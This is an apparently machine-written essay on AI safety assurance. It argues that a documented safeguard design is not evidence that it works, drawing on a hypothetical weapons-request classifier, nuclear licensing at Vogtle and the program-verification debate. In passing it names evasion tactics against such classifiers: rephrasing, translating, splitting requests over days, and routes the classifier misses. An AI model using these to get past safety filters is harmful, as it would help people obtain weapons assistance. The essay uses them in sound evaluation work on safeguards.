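# Design, evidence and authorization in AI safety: why a documented safety design does not show that it works

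## Three questions about a safeguard: how it should work, whether it works, and whether it may be used

AI safety is the field of research and practice that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether from misuse, accidents or the behavior of the systems themselves. Much of its practical work goes into safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to prevent or limit such harm. Examples include filtering what users can ask, limiting who gets access, and training a model to decline certain tasks. Companies that build large AI models describe their safeguards in published documents, which regulators, customers and journalists read to judge whether the systems are safe.

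A safety document can mix statements that answer three different questions about a safeguard. Some explain how it should work, some report whether it worked when someone tried it, and some record that a person or body with the authority to do so has allowed the system to run. Readers can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. For example, someone who reads a long, careful description of how a filter is meant to work may believe that it does work.

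### A classifier on a chat service

Suppose a company runs a public chat service on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies to requests. The company worries that someone will use the service to get help with a biological weapon, so its engineers add a classifier, a second, smaller model that scores each user message and draft reply for how likely the exchange is to concern making such a weapon. If the score is above a certain level, the service sends a refusal instead of the reply. This example is invented, including all its figures.

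A design claim answers the question of how the classifier should work. It states what a safeguard's builders mean it to do and how. In the example, the claim is that "The classifier scores every message and every reply, and the service withholds any reply that scores above 0.8." The engineers are best placed to make this claim because they know what they intended and what they built, but an outsider can still show that they are wrong. The code may show that the classifier scores only the user's messages, in which case the description is false. Or the description may be accurate but the mechanism inadequate, for instance if the service also accepts photographs and the classifier handles only text. Nobody can tell from the description how many weapons requests the classifier will stop, so that part of the claim is a prediction until someone tests it.

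Whether the classifier works is a question of evidence, meaning an observation or analysis whose result would probably have been different if the classifier did not work. Suppose testers send the service 1,000 requests for weapons help, and it answers 600 with the classifier off and 30 with it on. This result is evidence because a classifier that did nothing would have left the number near 600. A demonstration in which the service explains how to bake bread is not evidence that the classifier stops anything, because a broken classifier would also have let that question through. Anyone with access and skill can supply evidence, and the builders have no special authority over it. If an outside team sends the same service a new set of 1,000 requests and gets 300 answers, the team has corrected the company's result, regardless of what the engineers intended.

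The result applies to the configuration the testers used, meaning the exact system under test: the model weights (the numbers set during training), the system prompt (standing instructions the company places before every conversation), the tools, the safeguards switched on, the settings and the surroundings. Here, the configuration might be the March version of the chat model with web search off and the classifier's threshold at 0.8. If the public gets the June version with web search on, the figure of 30 in 1,000 may no longer hold.

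Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. If the company's specification calls for the classifier to stop at least 95 percent of the test requests that the model would otherwise answer, then stopping 570 out of 600 is just enough to pass. Validation means checking that a system that meets its specification also does what people need in actual use. Here, that includes stopping a determined person who rephrases the question, translates it, or spreads it over several days. If the 1,000 test requests were all blunt and in English, the classifier can pass verification but fail validation.

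Whether the service may run with this classifier is a question of authorization, which is a decision by someone with the proper authority that a system may operate under stated conditions. For example, the head of deployment might approve the service for adult users, with the classifier running on all accounts. Even a skilled tester cannot make this decision without that authority. The approval can be defective for reasons unrelated to the classifier's quality. The person who signed it may have lacked the power to do so, or the company may have left the classifier off for business accounts. The approval can also be a bad decision because it accepts too much risk. The service may still have been approved even if the classifier fails a test, but that approval does not make the classifier stop any more requests.

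Companies and regulators in several industries use safety cases to connect evidence to decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all of these apply. For the chat service, the company might set the objective that no user gets serious help toward a biological weapon, then argue that the service meets it, using the test results and stated assumptions about who uses the service and how.

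Buhl and colleagues presume that a system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. They want the argument to concern outcomes, so it is not enough to show that the design follows a standard or that the team used the best available tests. They also keep the argument separate from the decision. The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the people in charge then decide whether to go ahead. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

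### How the answers come apart

Each question can have a good answer while the others have a bad one or none at all.

| Combination | Design claim | Evidence | Authorization | The chat service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed but untested | Clear | None | None yet | The engineers have written up the classifier, and no one has attacked it |
| Tested and effective, though nobody knows why | Thin | Strong | Possible | Repeated attacks fail, but the engineers cannot say what in a message raises its score |
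| Permitted without evidence | Perhaps clear | None | Given | A manager approves the launch after reading the write-up |
| Well evidenced but refused | Clear | Strong | Refused | The tests went well, but the company has no staff to watch for new attacks after launch |

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that the discomfort many readers will feel about good results without an explanation is a poor guide to what we should permit. Hospitals let surgeons operate based on examinations, supervised practice and a record of outcomes, without requiring a theory of the surgeon's cognition. Understanding a mechanism does not guarantee good behavior either. The paper cites a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output handled the hazard. Good results are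 still good without an explanation, but engineers who do not know why a classifier works will find it harder to guess which new attack will break it. That difficulty is a reason to want more testing and perhaps narrower permission.

The proposal in the same paper also makes sense of refusing a system that tests well. Konrad and colleagues list six things that a deployment needs before anyone authorizes it, among them monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, and a plan for withdrawing permission. If one required item is missing, the authorization does not go ahead, however strong the rest. If all six are present, the responsible institution may consider the deployment, and it can still say no. This is an argument for a standard, and its authors do not claim to have validated it as a measure. (They also use "verification" for the whole arrangement of checks and institutions,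 which is much wider than checking against a specification.)

### Nuclear licensing and Vogtle Unit 3

United States law on nuclear power separates the steps more firmly than most laws do. Under Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 52), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certifies a standard reactor design. A company that wants to build a plant then applies for a combined license and can refer to the certified design in its application. POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone* explains that the combined license in effect authorizes construction, and that the application must already specify the inspections, tests and analyses the company will perform.

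These are called ITAAC, for "inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria." Each entry lists a design commitment, the work that will check it, and the result that will count as meeting it. The company may not operate the plant until the Commission finds that the criteria are met (eCFR, *Operation under a combined license*, section 52.103(g)).

Vogtle Unit 3, in Georgia, was the first reactor to go through the whole sequence. Its license application incorporated the certification rule for the AP1000, a Westinghouse design, according to the NRC staff's review. The NRC issued the license on February 10, 2012, according to its *Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations Part 52 Implementation Self-Assessment* (2013). The license contained 875 ITAAC entries, 819 from the AP1000 design documents and 56 about the site. By July 2022 there were 398. The NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document*,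 in which the staff explained their grounds for the final finding, attributes the drop to license changes that altered the list, partly by merging entries and removing duplicates. The drop therefore does not by itself mean that the company did less checking.

The licensee, Southern Nuclear Operating Company, performed the tests and sent the NRC a notice for each completed entry. Each notice had to summarize how the company had concluded that it had done the work and met the criterion. NRC staff reviewed every notice, but this review covered only the paperwork. The NRC targeted about 37 percent of the entries for inspection, in which inspectors would check whether the company had done the work properly. For the rest, the staff relied on the notices and on their broader inspection of how the company managed construction and corrected its own mistakes.

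Inspectors recorded 121 findings on Unit 3. Of these, 64 concerned specific acceptance criteria, and the NRC put all 64 in its lowest class of significance. The two most serious findings were outside that group and came from an inspection of the plant's safety-related electrical work that the NRC completed in July 2021. The AP1000 installation specification required a one-inch gap inside switchgear cabinets between safety-related wiring and other cables, but the builders had not kept it. The company had also failed to promptly identify cables that were too close together elsewhere and widespread deficiencies in the installation of seismic supports. The inspectors' account does not suggest that the specification was at fault, but someone who read only the specification would have wrongly believed that the gap was there. The company corrected the problems, and the NRC closed both findings after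 a further inspection in March 2022.

Southern Nuclear reported on July 29, 2022 that every entry was complete, and the NRC issued the finding that gave permission five days later, on August 3. The NRC's *Finding That the Acceptance Criteria in the Combined License Are Met* (2022) consists of two sentences, one stating that the criteria are met and one giving the date. It contains no test results, and the reasons are in the Basis Document. Andrea Veil, then director of the NRC's reactor office, signed it under authority that the commissioners had delegated to their staff in 2013.

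A combined license does not guarantee that the NRC will later make the finding. V.C. Summer Units 2 and 3, in South Carolina, received their licenses seven weeks after Vogtle, but the owner cancelled the reactors during construction, so the NRC never made the finding for them (Nist and Lopez-Santiago, 2024, *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report*).

The comparison with AI has limits. For Vogtle, the company and the regulator agreed on hundreds of criteria before most of the construction began. Nist and Lopez-Santiago report that the two sides still sometimes disagreed about what a criterion meant, because its wording was too strict or left terms undefined. The makers of the chat service have much less to rely on, because methods for AI safety cases are at an early stage, according to Buhl and colleagues. The nuclear rules may also change. The NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision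 of reactor licensing in July 2026, and the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that the final rule should appear in December.

### How the steps affect one another

The three questions are separate, but each may need answering more than once, because test results send engineers back to the design. If testers find that the classifier misses requests in Portuguese, the company will retrain it, and the earlier results will no longer describe the classifier in use. Part 52 has a procedure for this. When new information undermines the basis for a completed ITAAC entry, the company must tell the NRC and show that the entry still holds, which can mean repeating the test, checking in some other way, or applying to amend the license. Southern Nuclear sent such notices for three of Unit 3's entries. The design on file also kept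 changing. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned Report*, a set of slides, counts 195 requests to amend the licenses of Vogtle Units 3 and 4. That includes requests made for any reason, even those that only tidied the list of criteria.

Permission brings conditions on use. Vogtle's technical specifications, the limits within which operators must run the reactor, took effect when the NRC made its finding. Veil (2022), in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)*, told the commissioners that the company had to comply with the applicable specifications and license conditions before loading fuel, and that the staff did not verify this compliance as part of the finding. Similarly, if the head of deployment signs an approval that requires the chat service to run the classifier on all accounts, someone still has to check afterward that it does.

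## Why a design is a hypothesis until it is tested

Suppose that the head of deployment reads the engineers' design document before approving the chat service. In it, the engineers describe how the classifier scores messages and replies, and conclude that users cannot get help with a biological weapon. A reader can easily mistake a description of what the classifier is designed to stop for evidence that it does so, especially when the document is thorough.

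Henry Petroski, an engineering professor at Duke University who wrote several books about structural failure, treated a design as a hypothesis. According to Novel Investor's notes on his book *To Engineer Is Human*, engineers aim for a structure that will not fail and then try to prove themselves wrong. When a part fails, they change the design and test again, until they can think of no more ways for it to fail. Even then they can't be certain, because they may have overlooked something. In the same way, the classifier's design is a hypothesis about what will happen when strangers type messages that its engineers have never seen.

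### The premises between a specification and a working safeguard

The specification implies that the classifier works only if four premises hold:

1. The specification captures the hazard. This is false if the engineers asked for a classifier that catches messages about dangerous germs, and a user can get the same help by asking about laboratory equipment one piece at a time.
2. The engineers built the system to the specification. This is false if a programmer connected the classifier to the website and forgot the phone app.
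3. The components behave as the engineers assumed. This is false if the scoring model gives many dangerous messages a score of 0.6, or if the service sends replies unscored whenever the scoring server is overloaded.
4. The conditions of use stay within the engineers' assumptions. This is false if they had in mind a curious amateur typing in English, and the service meets a patient adversary who tries 200 phrasings in four languages.

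The document cannot show that these premises are true, because it would read the same if they were false. It would still say "the classifier scores every reply" if the programmer had forgotten to include the phone app. At Vogtle Unit 3, someone had to open the cabinets to find out that the builders had not kept the one-inch gap.

A design document can sometimes reveal a false premise, for instance when the engineers describe a text classifier for a service that also accepts photographs. It can also list the engineers' assumptions so that testers know what to check.

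A reader who is fairly confident about each premise should be much less confident about the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each premise a 90 percent chance of being true, provided the ones above it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. The classifier might still work by luck when a premise is false, so 66 percent is the minimum chance that it works.

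Experience with aircraft suggests that the premise to doubt most is that the safety requirements deal with the hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the engineering of safety-critical systems into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do there, look for hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with the hazards. They then specify how the system will work, verify the specification and the finished system against the requirements, and assemble the overall safety argument. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures that did occur to the earlier check that the requirements deal with the hazards, and sometimes to the steps before it.

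One example is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that could push the airplane's nose down. The engineers had not dealt with the possibility that a single faulty sensor would activate it. A reader of the requirements would have had trouble noticing this omission, because nothing in a document marks a hazard that nobody thought of. Other industries may do worse than aviation. Aircraft makers verify software slowly and at great expense, using methods they know well. A company that releases a new chat model every few months may make mistakes in the later steps as well as in the requirements.

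### Models, the world and the moon over Greenland

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signaled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. The alarm was caused by the station's radar reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the alarm because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader was in New York.

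Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that the alarm would probably have happened even if someone had proved the warning program correct. Programmers work from a model of the world, a simplified description that omits some features, and they write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof of correctness compares the program with the specification, so it cannot reveal that the model leaves out the moon. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such results "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

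He also showed how a specification can miss what its author wants even when the world is simple. Suppose a programmer specifies that, given a number C, the program must produce two numbers A and B whose product is C. She proves that her program does this, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14. This meets the specification, but she wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to rule out 1. If she rules it out, the program may return −1 and −14. The list of things to rule out for a refrigerator never ends. The buyer specifies the temperature, the volume and the power consumption, but does not think to add that it must not throw things across the kitchen when someone opens the door. People fill such gaps with common sense when they read contracts.

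Smith's argument also applies to some tests. A simulation uses the designers' model, so it can miss what they missed. If the chat company's engineers picture an attacker who asks blunt questions in English, they may write both the specification and the test requests with that attacker in mind, and the test will not correct their assumption.

In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposes writing two specifications for any program that acts on the world. In his example, a program directs landings at an airport. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for instance that it clears an airplane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. The other is that the airplanes land safely, which also depends on the sensors, the radio, the pilots' obedience and any airplanes not using the system. McCarthy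 thought discussions that ignored this distinction were "doomed to confusion." The chat company's document contains both kinds of statement. "The service withholds any reply that scores above 0.8" is about inputs and outputs, while "users cannot get help with a biological weapon" is about the world. The engineers have described machinery only for the first.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist can never test a single hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from it, she must add assumptions about her instruments, her materials and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, she knows that something in the whole group is wrong, but not which part. One of Duhem's examples is Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Many physicists took this to refute the theory that light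 consists of particles. Duhem replied that it refuted only the combination of the particle theory and the other assumptions used to predict that light would travel faster in water, so someone could have kept the particles and changed one of those assumptions.

When a tester gets a weapons recipe out of a chat service, the classifier may have given it a low score, the server may have been overloaded, or the tester may have used the phone app. If the company blames the server rather than the classifier, it may be right, and it can check by repeating the request when traffic is low. But if it finds a new excuse after every failure, no test will ever count against the design. An engineer can limit such excuses by writing down the assumptions before the test, including what the classifier should do when the server is overloaded.

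### Fetzer and the computer scientists

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), James Fetzer, a philosopher then at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which causes things to happen in a physical machine. People can prove things about logical structures by deduction alone, but they can learn what a physical machine will do only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concludes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance by proof "is not even a theoretical possibility."

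In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the magazine that had published Fetzer, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) accused him of attacking a "straw man." They said that he cited nobody who claimed an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs in many technical papers. Fetzer answered that he had found the claim in the work of the famous computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He added that he had never called verification useless, but objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee what a program will do.

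Whether anybody held the view that Fetzer attacked depends partly on one sentence of Hoare's. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare as writing in 1969 that one can in principle find all the consequences of executing a program from its text, by deduction alone. This does sound like that view, but the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that the quotation omitted the words "in any given environment." He also noted that Hoare, after presenting programming as a branch of mathematics in a later essay, had conceded that "all the actual evidence is against" this picture. Barwise, a logician, replied that "environment" could mean the machine's actual surroundings or a mathematical description of them. He thought Fetzer was right if Hoare meant the actual surroundings.

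McCarthy's paper further complicates the charge of a straw man. He wrote that the goal of program verification was "to eliminate testing the program on cases." But he also listed five ways in which a verified program could still go wrong: the machine might fail, the manual might describe the machine incorrectly, the compiler (which translates the program for the machine) might contain errors, the program that checks the proof might be faulty, and the specification might differ from what the customer wanted. So the ten letter writers had a good case that leading researchers did not promise certainty about physical machines, though at least one of those researchers hoped that proofs would replace a great deal of testing.

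Fetzer's critics mostly accepted that proofs give no certainty about physical machines, but disagreed about how much this matters. As Barwise reports, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young described verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. John Dobson and Brian Randell wrote that one can refute the hypothesis "this program will execute correctly" but never prove it, and that a proof shows only that certain kinds of errors are impossible. Barwise compared program verification to other applied mathematics. He thought mathematical models of computers are unusually good, so a proof based on one is a reliable guide to what the machine will compute. He thought models of the people who use the computer are much worse, and that the solar system is easy to model compared with people.

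In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) looks back on the dispute from the verifiers' side and says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing completely. The team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of its functions, still tests what the proof assumes and whether the verified interface is the one they intended. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models," which is almost exactly Smith's view. Her remark comes from a column that egdaylight quotes on a computing-history blog. The dispute was about proofs, the strongest support a design can have on paper, and the chat company's document contains no proof.

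### What a good document is worth

A design document can still inform a reader's judgment. She can calculate how much it should change her mind if she can estimate how often working safeguards come with a document of that quality, and how often failing ones do. The figures here are illustrative, and "works" means that, in actual use, the classifier stops at least 95 percent of the weapons requests that the model would otherwise answer.

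Suppose that before reading the document, a reader is 70 percent confident that the classifier works, based on what she knows about similar classifiers. She thinks that 95 percent of working safeguards and 90 percent of failing ones come with a document this good. Out of 1,000 such safeguards, 700 would work, and 665 of those would have a good document. The other 300 would fail, and 270 of those would have a good document. Of the 935 safeguards with good documents, 665 work, or about 71 percent, so reading the document raises her confidence by about one percentage point.

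The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the document if the safeguard works, divided by the probability of seeing it if the safeguard fails. Here it is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The reader multiplies her odds by this ratio, so a ratio of exactly 1 would leave them unchanged. The document raises her odds from 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1, to about 2.46 to 1, which is again 71 percent. A skeptic who started at 20 percent would end at about 21 percent.

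More documents of the same kind do not help much. Raising the reader's confidence from 70 to 80 percent would take ten of them, assuming the quality of each is independent of the others. If the same team writes all ten, the later ones add even less.

She would learn more from a missing or sloppy document. In the same imaginary group, 35 working safeguards and 30 failing ones lack a good document, so her confidence would fall to about 54 percent. Nearly every competent team can write a good document, so a team that doesn't is a reason for concern.

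How well the safeguard is documented matters less to this calculation than how often failing safeguards are documented equally well:

| Failing safeguards with an equally good document | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after reading, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 71% |
| 60% | 1.58 | 79% |
| 30% | 3.17 | 88% |
| 5% | 19 | 98% |

A document is therefore stronger evidence when a team with a failing safeguard would have had trouble writing it. This could be because the company had to check every sentence against the running code before publishing. Smith says that programmers who try to prove a program correct often find bugs, and the same is probably true of engineers who have to state exactly what their classifier does on each type of account. It could also be because outside reviewers rejected weak designs, or because the company had to pay a large penalty for a false statement.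 Most of the extra value then comes from the check, the review or the threat of the penalty, so a reader who wants to use a low figure from the table should find out whether any of these was in place.

A polished design document is a poor reason to assume a low chance of failure, because a company can hire a good writer, or have a language model draft the document, without learning anything about whether its classifier works.

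### The standard bridge

Engineers trust the drawings for a standard type of highway bridge before any truck has crossed it, and they are right to. A bridge engineer may therefore object that it is far too skeptical to treat a design as a hypothesis until it is tested.

They are right because other people have already done much of the testing. Thousands of trucks have crossed similar bridges, laboratories have broken samples of the same steel, and engineers have studied the bridges that fell down. The drawings connect the new bridge to that record. Very few failing bridges come with correct drawings of a standard type, so the drawings have a high likelihood ratio. But this depends on the new bridge resembling the old ones in the ways that matter, so that resemblance is the claim to check.

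John Roebling, a German-born engineer who built suspension bridges in the United States, had to decide which similarities to earlier bridges mattered. British engineers believed that a suspension bridge could not carry a heavy train and withstand the wind at a reasonable cost. According to an article by NASA (2013), Roebling studied the failures of earlier suspension bridges to learn how to keep the wind from destroying a deck. He used a heavy deck, stiffening trusses, and extra cables to restrain movement. His bridge over the Niagara Gorge opened in 1855 and was the first suspension bridge to carry trains, as Petroski recounts in an article for Tau Beta Pi, the engineering honor society. Past failures supported Roebling's rules well, but the British had also reasoned from experience, and engineers could tell who was right only after trains had crossed the bridge.

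By the 1930s, designers wanted suspension bridges to look more elegant. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was very light and thin, and it collapsed in the wind in 1940, a few months after opening. It was the same general type of bridge as Roebling's, but it lacked the weight and stiffness that had protected his. The Independent's *To Forgive Design, Understanding Failure, By Henry Petroski*, a review of one of Petroski's later books, reports that model tests before construction had shown that the bridge would move in the wind. The review also gives Petroski's warning that a "proven" design becomes doubtful when engineers use it as the basis for something more sophisticated.

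A long record of success can hide this kind of problem. In a lecture described by Northwestern University (2012), Petroski asked his audience to imagine that the *Titanic* had missed the iceberg. Every later Atlantic crossing would have seemed to confirm that the ship was unsinkable. Yet a sinkable ship would also have completed those crossings if it hit nothing. They would have provided evidence about the engines and navigation, but almost none about what would happen in a collision. So anyone relying on past successes needs to know whether they include the conditions that could make the new system fail.

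### How far the reply holds for new AI models

The chat company could also argue from similarity. Suppose it used the same type of classifier last year, attackers failed to get past it, and the engineers built the new one in the same way. That is some evidence that the new classifier will work, and it may be part of why the reader started at 70 percent. But she has several reasons to trust this comparison less than the one for the bridge.

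Nobody specified the classifier's behavior line by line. The instruction to withhold replies that score above 0.8 is ordinary code that a programmer can read, but the scores come from a model that the engineers trained on examples of dangerous and harmless messages. They can specify the result they want, such as a score above 0.8 for every dangerous message, but they have not written down how the model should get from the words to the score. An inspector could check the one-inch gap at Vogtle with a ruler, but to check whether the engineers "built the classifier to the specification," someone has to send it messages and look at the scores, so even this premise requires a test of behavior.

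As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, engineers normally show that a system meets its specification by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is rarely possible for learned behavior. Developers of general-purpose models also do not know all the products in which other companies will use their models, so they cannot do much of the early work of describing the environment and finding its hazards. The companies that build the products have to do that work.

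Small differences also matter more in software than in physical structures. A bridge will usually bend only slightly more under a truck slightly heavier than the ones engineers have tested. Paulson notes that experienced drivers can predict from a short test drive how a car will handle a steep hill. He compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A trained classifier can also react sharply to a small change, scoring a dangerous request at 0.9 and a rewording of it at 0.3.

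Finally, the chat service has adversaries. An attacker can choose each message after seeing what happened to the last one, whereas the wind doesn't adapt to a bridge's weak points. If the company's old classifier survived a year of attacks, its record covers only the attacks people tried that year. Past failures are a better guide to the new classifier than past successes. When a trick has defeated several earlier classifiers, testers have good reason to try it on the new one, much as Roebling studied fallen bridges before designing his own.

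However, unlike bridge builders, the company can attack a copy of the classifier thousands of times in an afternoon without hurting anyone, so it has less need to rely on similarity. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that critical computer systems typically need fewer than one failure in a billion demands, and that testing alone cannot justify a claim of such reliability. Engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for today's trained models, and they regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

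They recommend trusting the trained model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components that engineers can understand. In a chemical plant, for example, an ordinary pressure valve could limit the damage from an AI controller's mistakes. The chat service is a harder case. The classifier that guards the chat model has to recognize a weapons request in ordinary language, so the engineers had to make it a trained model too.

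## How to sort the statements in a safety document

A reader can find out how much of a safety document rests on tests without knowing much about classifiers. She lists the document's statements about safety and labels each one as a design claim, evidence, authorization or a promise. A promise states what the company will do, such as "We will retest the classifier after every major update." She can only check later whether the company kept it.

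The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy out every statement about safety, and split any sentence that makes two. "Our tested classifier blocks weapons requests" contains a design claim (it blocks them) and a report that somebody ran a test.
2. Label each statement as a design claim, evidence, an authorization or a promise.
3. For each piece of evidence, note the test, the system, the date, the tester and the result. Leave a blank where the company gives nothing.
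4. Beside each design claim, write down the evidence the company offers for it, or "none."

Suppose the chat company publishes a short launch document. The statements in this table are invented.

| Statement | Label | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| "The classifier is designed to score every message and reply." | Design claim | Evidence: none |
| "Our robust safeguards ensure that nobody can get help with a biological weapon." | Design claim | Evidence: the March test |
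| "In March, outside testers sent the service 1,000 weapons requests, and it answered 30." | Evidence | No names for the testers, no version of the service |
| "Our safety committee has reviewed and approved the launch." | Authorization | No conditions given |
| "We will retest the classifier after every major update." | Promise | No definition of "major" |

A reader who writes the March test next to the claim that nobody can get help can see that they conflict, because the service answered 30 requests. She may also notice that the company does not report how many requests the service answered with the classifier off. If the chat model alone would have refused 960 of the requests, the classifier stopped only 10.

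"None" means that the company offers no evidence in this document. It may have published test results elsewhere, so the reader should check any references before writing "none". It may also have kept the results private because they would help attackers. If a named outside group has seen the results, the reader can note that and rely on it as far as she trusts the group.

She should label each statement by its content, whatever heading it appears under. People who write safety documents often use "evidence" more broadly than a tester would. UK Ministry of Defence guidance, MOD (2007), allows a safety case's evidence to include "judgmental information" alongside test results. An engineer's opinion that the classifier is adequate may be worth having, but it does not replace a test.

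### Wordings that mislead

The phrase "is designed to" describes an intention. "The classifier is designed to stop weapons requests" would be true even if the classifier missed every such request, as long as its engineers meant it to stop them. "Intended to" and "aims to" work the same way. A company that has not yet tested its safeguard can use these phrases honestly, and it is usually the reader who mistakes them for claims that the safeguard works.

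Writing "ensures" states the same intention as a guaranteed result. No set of tests can support a guarantee about everything strangers will type, so a reader should treat the sentence as a design claim and look for a number that could replace it. For example, "The classifier stopped 570 of the 600 requests that the model would otherwise have answered" is a weaker claim that someone could check.

"Has been reviewed" supports only the conclusion that somebody looked at something. A reader still needs to know who reviewed it, what they looked at, what they concluded, and whether they could have stopped the launch. Even a formal audit can be shallow. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, quotes a former railway inspector who gave evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. The inspector complained that auditors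 tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

"Robust" should mean that a safeguard keeps working when conditions change or people attack it. The claim is incomplete until the company says which changes or attacks it covers, and only tests of those can support it. A classifier might work on misspelled requests but fail when someone translates them into Portuguese.

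"May" and "as appropriate" weaken promises. A company that "may consider" delaying a release has kept its word whether it delays or not.

### Statements from companies' documents

Sentences in real documents often do several of these jobs at once. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. In a passage on the security of its models, OpenAI writes that "independent assessments validate effectiveness," which is a report that evidence exists. A nearby list names the kinds of assessment, including staged attacks, SOC 2 Type II audits and certification to the ISO 27001 security standard. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, because in a SOC 2 Type II audit an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. But it doesn't give the dates, testers or results. OpenAI then writes that its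 approach "ensures" that it can keep its most important assets confidential while it develops AI, which is more than any audit could show.

OpenAI also writes that a model whose risks are too high even with safeguards in place "is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented." This is a promise, though the present tense makes it look like a description. It is useful because people could hold OpenAI to it, but doing so would be hard because OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk. It says that severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not how likely such an incident can be before the risk is too high.

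OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts," which is neither evidence nor a promise. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, commits to developing detailed tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models." This commitment appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of excerpts by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is easier to check than OpenAI's statement because an outsider can see when Magic releases such a model and ask for the tests.

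METR also quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an older document that the company still uses. There OpenAI requires models above a certain level of capability to have "robust and effective safeguards" before release. This is a rule that OpenAI has set for itself, so it belongs with the promises, though someone skimming the page could mistake it for praise of existing safeguards. In the same excerpt, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, "reviews and approves these threat models." This statement is an authorization of OpenAI's descriptions of how people might cause harm with a model. It doesn't show whether any safeguard would stop them.

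A framework is a general plan, so not every missing piece of evidence should count against it. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards, the reports that accompany particular models at launch. It also says it writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that justification fail. It treats a single test of what a model can do as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to make the model do more. A reader who finds "none" beside a design claim in the framework should therefore look in the system card next.

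System cards do report real tests, but many of these tests measure how dangerous a model is. According to METR, OpenAI found that, before it added safeguards, models such as deep research were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. METR also describes Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A reader can identify the test, the system and the tester from METR's description, and can go to Anthropic's own report for the date and the result.

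Neither company's tests were evidence that a classifier works, because the results would have been the same with a broken classifier. OpenAI's finding supports the claim that its model needs safeguards. Tests like Anthropic's can support the claim that a model is safe to release without a classifier, if they show that the model can't help anyone build a weapon. But once a company says that its model is dangerous and that a safeguard contains the danger, the reader needs results from a test with the safeguard on.

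### How the companies' frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, did a much larger exercise of this kind, scoring the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. Most of the team worked at SaferAI, an organization that rates companies' risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies and analyzes risks, how it decides what is acceptable, what it does about the risks, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. For each of the 780 scores, the team recorded quotations from the framework, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so an outsider can dispute any single score.

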